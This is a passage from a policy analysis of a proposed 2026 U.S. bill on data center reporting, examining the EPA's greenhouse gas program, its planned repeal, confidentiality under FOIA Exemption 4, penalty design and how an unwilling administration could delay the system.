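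After a company files a report, the software compares it with the company's earlier reports, reports from similar sites and data from other agencies. EPA staff review the figures that the software flags and contact the company if one looks wrong. The company must then explain the figure or correct it and file again. It must also keep the records behind each report for at least three years.

Much of this would work for data centers. A site that can draw at most 80 MW can't use more than 700,800 MWh in a 365-day year, so the software could flag a report of 900,000 MWh. It could also check whether a site's total energy use equals its computing energy multiplied by its PUE. Noise and electronic waste would be much harder to check, because staff would have few outside figures for comparison.

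The program already covers some data centers that generate their own power. Gas turbines of typical efficiency reach its 25,000-ton threshold at an average output of about 5 MW. A campus that generated 60 MW from gas all year would emit roughly 280,000 tons. Most data centers don't have to report because the program doesn't count emissions from emergency generators or purchased power.

### The plan to end most of it

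In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end reporting for nearly all of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program's 47 categories of emitters and suppliers, and to suspend it until 2034 for most of the oil and gas industry. The EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025) argues that the Clean Air Act allows the agency to require continuous reports only if they closely serve one of the law's purposes, such as setting or enforcing a pollution standard. The agency said it had not used most of the data for those purposes.

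Cost was the other main reason. The EPA estimated that reporting cost companies $303 million a year, or about $37,000 for each reporter. In its announcement, the EPA (2025) said the savings could reach $2.4 billion and that the program had "no material impact" on improving health or the environment. The claim of no material impact is hard to reconcile with the studies linking the program to lower emissions, although those studies can't rule out other causes.

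Critics object that the EPA considered too few of the data's uses. Jenks and Dewey (2025), in *EPA Proposes to End Greenhouse Gas Reporting*, point out that the agency used the reports to write standards for power plants, landfills and oil and gas sites. States use them to check their own emissions figures, and companies use them to compare themselves with rivals. The Treasury uses them to decide who qualifies for a tax credit for storing carbon dioxide underground. Without a federal program, companies might have to answer several state and federal requests.

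The EPA suggested that voluntary reporting could replace the program, but admitted that voluntary reports might be "incomplete or piecemeal" and hard to verify. The 2026 bill's sponsors could quote that admission to support a mandate.

The agency's legal argument would not defeat the bill, because Congress would be ordering the reports directly. The argument could make the bill more useful. Jenks and Dewey warn that if courts accept the EPA's reading of the Clean Air Act as the only possible one, future administrations will have less power to restore continuous reporting under that law. Those administrations would then need a new law to build a similar system. But the argument shows that the current EPA would probably view the bill unfavorably, because it requires reports without setting any limits that those reports could help enforce.

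Many oil and gas companies publicly asked the EPA to keep the program while privately lobbying to weaken its methane rules, according to *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026). One consultant predicted that a new way of calculating methane emissions would raise some companies' reported figures fourfold to tenfold. Technology companies might similarly accept a reporting law and then fight over whether to count certificates for clean power or the water that power plants use.

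In December 2026 the program still exists, but its data are almost a year late. Companies would normally have reported their 2025 emissions by March 31, 2026. In February the EPA moved the deadline to October 30, by which time it expected to have finished the repeal, according to Chemnick's *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (2026). The National Association of Manufacturers had asked for a delay. In April, environmental groups challenged the new deadline in a federal appeals court, arguing that it kept vital information from the public, according to Bloomberg Government's *Green Groups Sue EPA Over Latest Greenhouse Gas Reporting Delay* (2026).

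The EPA then missed its target for the repeal. On October 8 it again moved the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions, to March 10, 2027. In a notice to companies, the EPA (2026) said it needed more time to consider comments, and that companies should be able to benefit from any changes it made to the 2025 requirements. Unless the agency also moves the deadline for 2026 emissions, reports for the two years will be due within three weeks of each other.

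### Staff, research and policy under Zeldin

The EPA has lost many of the people it would need for the bill's wider tasks. In July 2025 the agency announced that it would cut its workforce by almost a quarter, from 16,155 that January to 12,448. It also said it would close its Office of Research and Development, its main science office, and set up a smaller office for applied science.

Checking the annual reports would not take many staff. If the bill covered all 555 operating campuses on Cleanview's list, and each report took three working days to review, seven or eight people could do it. The one-year study is a much bigger problem because it would require experts on mining, chip manufacturing, water, noise and electricity forecasting.

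Administrator Lee Zeldin's recent decisions mostly reduce what companies must do. In September 2026 the EPA repealed most of the Biden administration's greenhouse gas limits for power plants and proposed to repeal the rest (EPA, 2026). In October it gave certain industrial sites three more years, until June 2030, to prepare plans for their worst possible chemical spills (Johansson, 2026, *EPA Gives More Time for Facility Response Plans*).

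*The University of Maryland steps up to develop a U.S. Greenhouse Gas* (Lyon, 2026), a post for the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, reports that the agency also failed to release its annual inventory of national greenhouse gas emissions two years in a row. The university produced a substitute. Outsiders can estimate national emissions from other sources, but they couldn't do the same for the water use of a particular data center.

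### What companies could keep secret

How much the EPA could withhold under Exemption 4 depends on what counts as confidential. For decades, courts generally treated information that companies had to submit as confidential if publishing it would cause them substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019).

The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much money each store received through the food stamp program. A grocery trade group went to court to keep the figures private and won. The Court ruled that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. It did not decide whether the promise is required.

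In guidance issued after the ruling, the Justice Department told agencies to consider what the government said when it collected the information. A company will usually struggle to claim that its figures are confidential if the agency made clear that it would publish them. The EPA could therefore prevent many disputes by stating on its forms that it will publish each site's electricity and water use. The bill would support this approach because it requires operators to prepare their reports for public disclosure. However, an agency that wanted to protect the industry could instead promise secrecy, which would strengthen companies' claims under Exemption 4.

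| Item | How companies treat it now | Strength of a secrecy claim |
|---|---|---|
| Total electricity | Meta has published figures by location; many landlords publish only combined totals | Varies by company; weak if the EPA announces that it will publish |
| Water use | Some companies publish it, and some city utilities must release it | Usually weak, especially if the figure is already public |
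| Generator emissions | Air permits and state records often contain similar figures | Weakest of the four |
| Performance per watt | Companies rarely publish it for a whole site | Strongest, because it could reveal the efficiency of their hardware and software |

Because the test depends on what each owner does, the most secretive companies could have the best claims. Meta would find it hard to argue that an electricity figure it has published for years is confidential, while a landlord that had never disclosed its electricity use would have a better argument. A 2016 amendment also requires agencies to foresee some harm before they withhold information, but courts have not settled how much harm a company must show under Exemption 4.

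The EPA could avoid hundreds of separate disputes by following the approach of its greenhouse gas program, where it decided through public rulemaking which types of data were confidential for everyone in an industry. EPA's *Historical Rulemakings* also records a plan to publish totals and averages of data that the agency couldn't release for individual sites. The agency could do this for performance per watt if enough companies reported it. If only two companies did, either could use the average to work out the other's figure.

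### Public access to emission data

The Clean Air Act allows less secrecy. When the EPA collects information under that law, it can't withhold "emission data" as a trade secret. The agency defines the term to include the amount and type of pollution a source releases, and it can also cover details of how the source operates if people need them to work out its emissions.

This broad definition caused trouble for the greenhouse gas program, because companies calculate many emissions from sensitive figures such as production or the makeup of their raw materials. In 2014 the EPA finalized a solution that lets companies enter some of these figures into software, which calculates the emissions without keeping the inputs. The public can see the emissions while the company's production figures stay private.

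The emission-data rule probably wouldn't apply automatically to reports under the 2026 bill. The bill never mentions the Clean Air Act, gives the EPA separate authority to collect the reports, and applies Exemption 4 to all of them. An operator could therefore argue that even its turbine emissions data should be protected from disclosure, although its case would be weak if the figures already appeared in a state record.

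The EPA could avoid the argument by also requesting emission data for turbines and generators under the Clean Air Act. But it would first have to drop its current view that continuous reporting must closely serve a specific purpose of that law, or show that these reports do. It would be simpler for Congress to add a sentence to the bill requiring emission data to be public. Neither change would cover water, noise or the electricity a site buys, because the Clean Air Act rule applies only to air emissions.

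### Two operators that break the rules

If a company with an 80 MW data center filed no report, the EPA could fine it once the report was six months late, but wouldn't have to.

The EPA would largely decide the size of the fine. At $1 per megawatt per day, the company would owe about $15,000 after six months, which is trivial for the owner of such a site. At $1,000, it would owe about $15 million. The bill would allow either rate, so the EPA should publish a formula before the first reports are due. Otherwise companies will have little idea how much they could be fined, and each administration could treat them differently.

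Suppose another company files on time but reports only its electricity use. EPA staff could write to the company, call its managers or name it publicly, but they couldn't fine it. The Justice Department might ask a court to order the company to comply, but the bill doesn't expressly provide for such a lawsuit.

The greenhouse gas program's software could partly close this gap. If the EPA made every required item a critical field, the website would reject any report without water or pollution figures. A company whose report was rejected would have submitted nothing, so the agency could fine it after six months. The company could challenge this interpretation in court, or fill the blanks with careless estimates. The checks after filing might catch the estimates, but the EPA would again have to ask for a correction.

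Existing reporting laws are much tougher. Under the greenhouse gas program, failing to report, collect data, keep records or use the right calculation method violates the Clean Air Act, and each day counts as a separate violation. The Toxics Release Inventory also has daily penalties. These are the maximum rates the EPA set in January 2025:

| Reporting system | When the EPA can seek a penalty | Maximum | Total after 183 days for one violation |
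|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 bill | Only if no report arrives within six months | Not specified | Not specified |
| Toxics Release Inventory | As soon as a company breaks a reporting requirement | $71,545 a day | About $13 million |
| Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program | As soon as a company breaks a reporting requirement | $124,426 a day, imposed by a court | About $23 million |

The EPA usually settles for far less than these maximums, but the threat of them gives companies a strong reason to answer its letters. The laws behind the two older systems also let private citizens sue companies over certain violations if the government doesn't act. The Supreme Court limited this right for toxic releases in 1998, when it ruled that a group couldn't sue a company that had already filed its overdue reports. The 2026 bill has no similar provision, so neighbors of a data center would depend on the EPA to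 enforce it.

The bill would let the EPA choose whether to issue any penalty, which is a serious weakness if the agency doesn't want to enforce the law. In *Behind closed doors, Trump EPA worked with White House to help polluters*, the Environmental Defense Fund, a frequent opponent of the administration, says emails it obtained show the administration continuing to give industrial sites "free passes to pollute". The emails don't concern reporting rules, but the accusation that the agency favors polluters makes its discretion over penalties a concern.

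### What an unwilling administration could delay

The EPA could miss the one-year deadline for the study, but anyone with legal standing could then ask a court to enforce it. The reporting requirements have no deadline, so anyone suing over a delay would have to prove that it was unreasonable. Courts are often reluctant to change an agency's priorities on that basis, especially when the agency has too little money or staff.

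An administration could also slow the work at almost every stage. NIST could put off convening the consortium, and the EPA could say it was waiting for the consortium's advice. The EPA could then take years to draft the requirements and consider public comments. The White House budget office would normally have to approve the reporting form too. Once the system was running, the EPA could postpone each year's reports, as it has with those on greenhouse gases, or leave them unpublished for months.

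Congress gave the EPA clearer instructions when it ordered greenhouse gas reporting in a spending law signed on December 26, 2007. That law provided at least $3.5 million and gave the agency nine months to publish a draft rule and 18 months to finish it. Congress added at least $6.5 million in 2009. The EPA still published the final rule about four months late, and the public didn't see the first data until January 2012. If the 2026 bill's sponsors reintroduced it and it became law in mid-2027, the first public reports would appear in mid-2031 at the same pace. The EPA would have to match that pace without a deadline or dedicated funding.

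A later Congress could also block part of the system without repealing it. The EPA's 2009 greenhouse gas rule required reports on emissions from livestock manure, but Congress has repeatedly barred the agency from spending money to collect them, and the EPA has never collected any. Lawmakers who opposed data center reporting could do the same with questions about water or carbon emissions, for example.

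A reporting system would be harder to stop once it was running. The EPA has spent more than a year trying to repeal most of the greenhouse gas program and still has to answer public comments and defend its decision in court. If it had never written the original rule, it could have achieved the same result by doing nothing. The bill's sponsors could reduce the risk that the EPA never starts the system by setting a date on which operators must start reporting electricity, water and fuel use, even if the EPA hasn't finished the other requirements.
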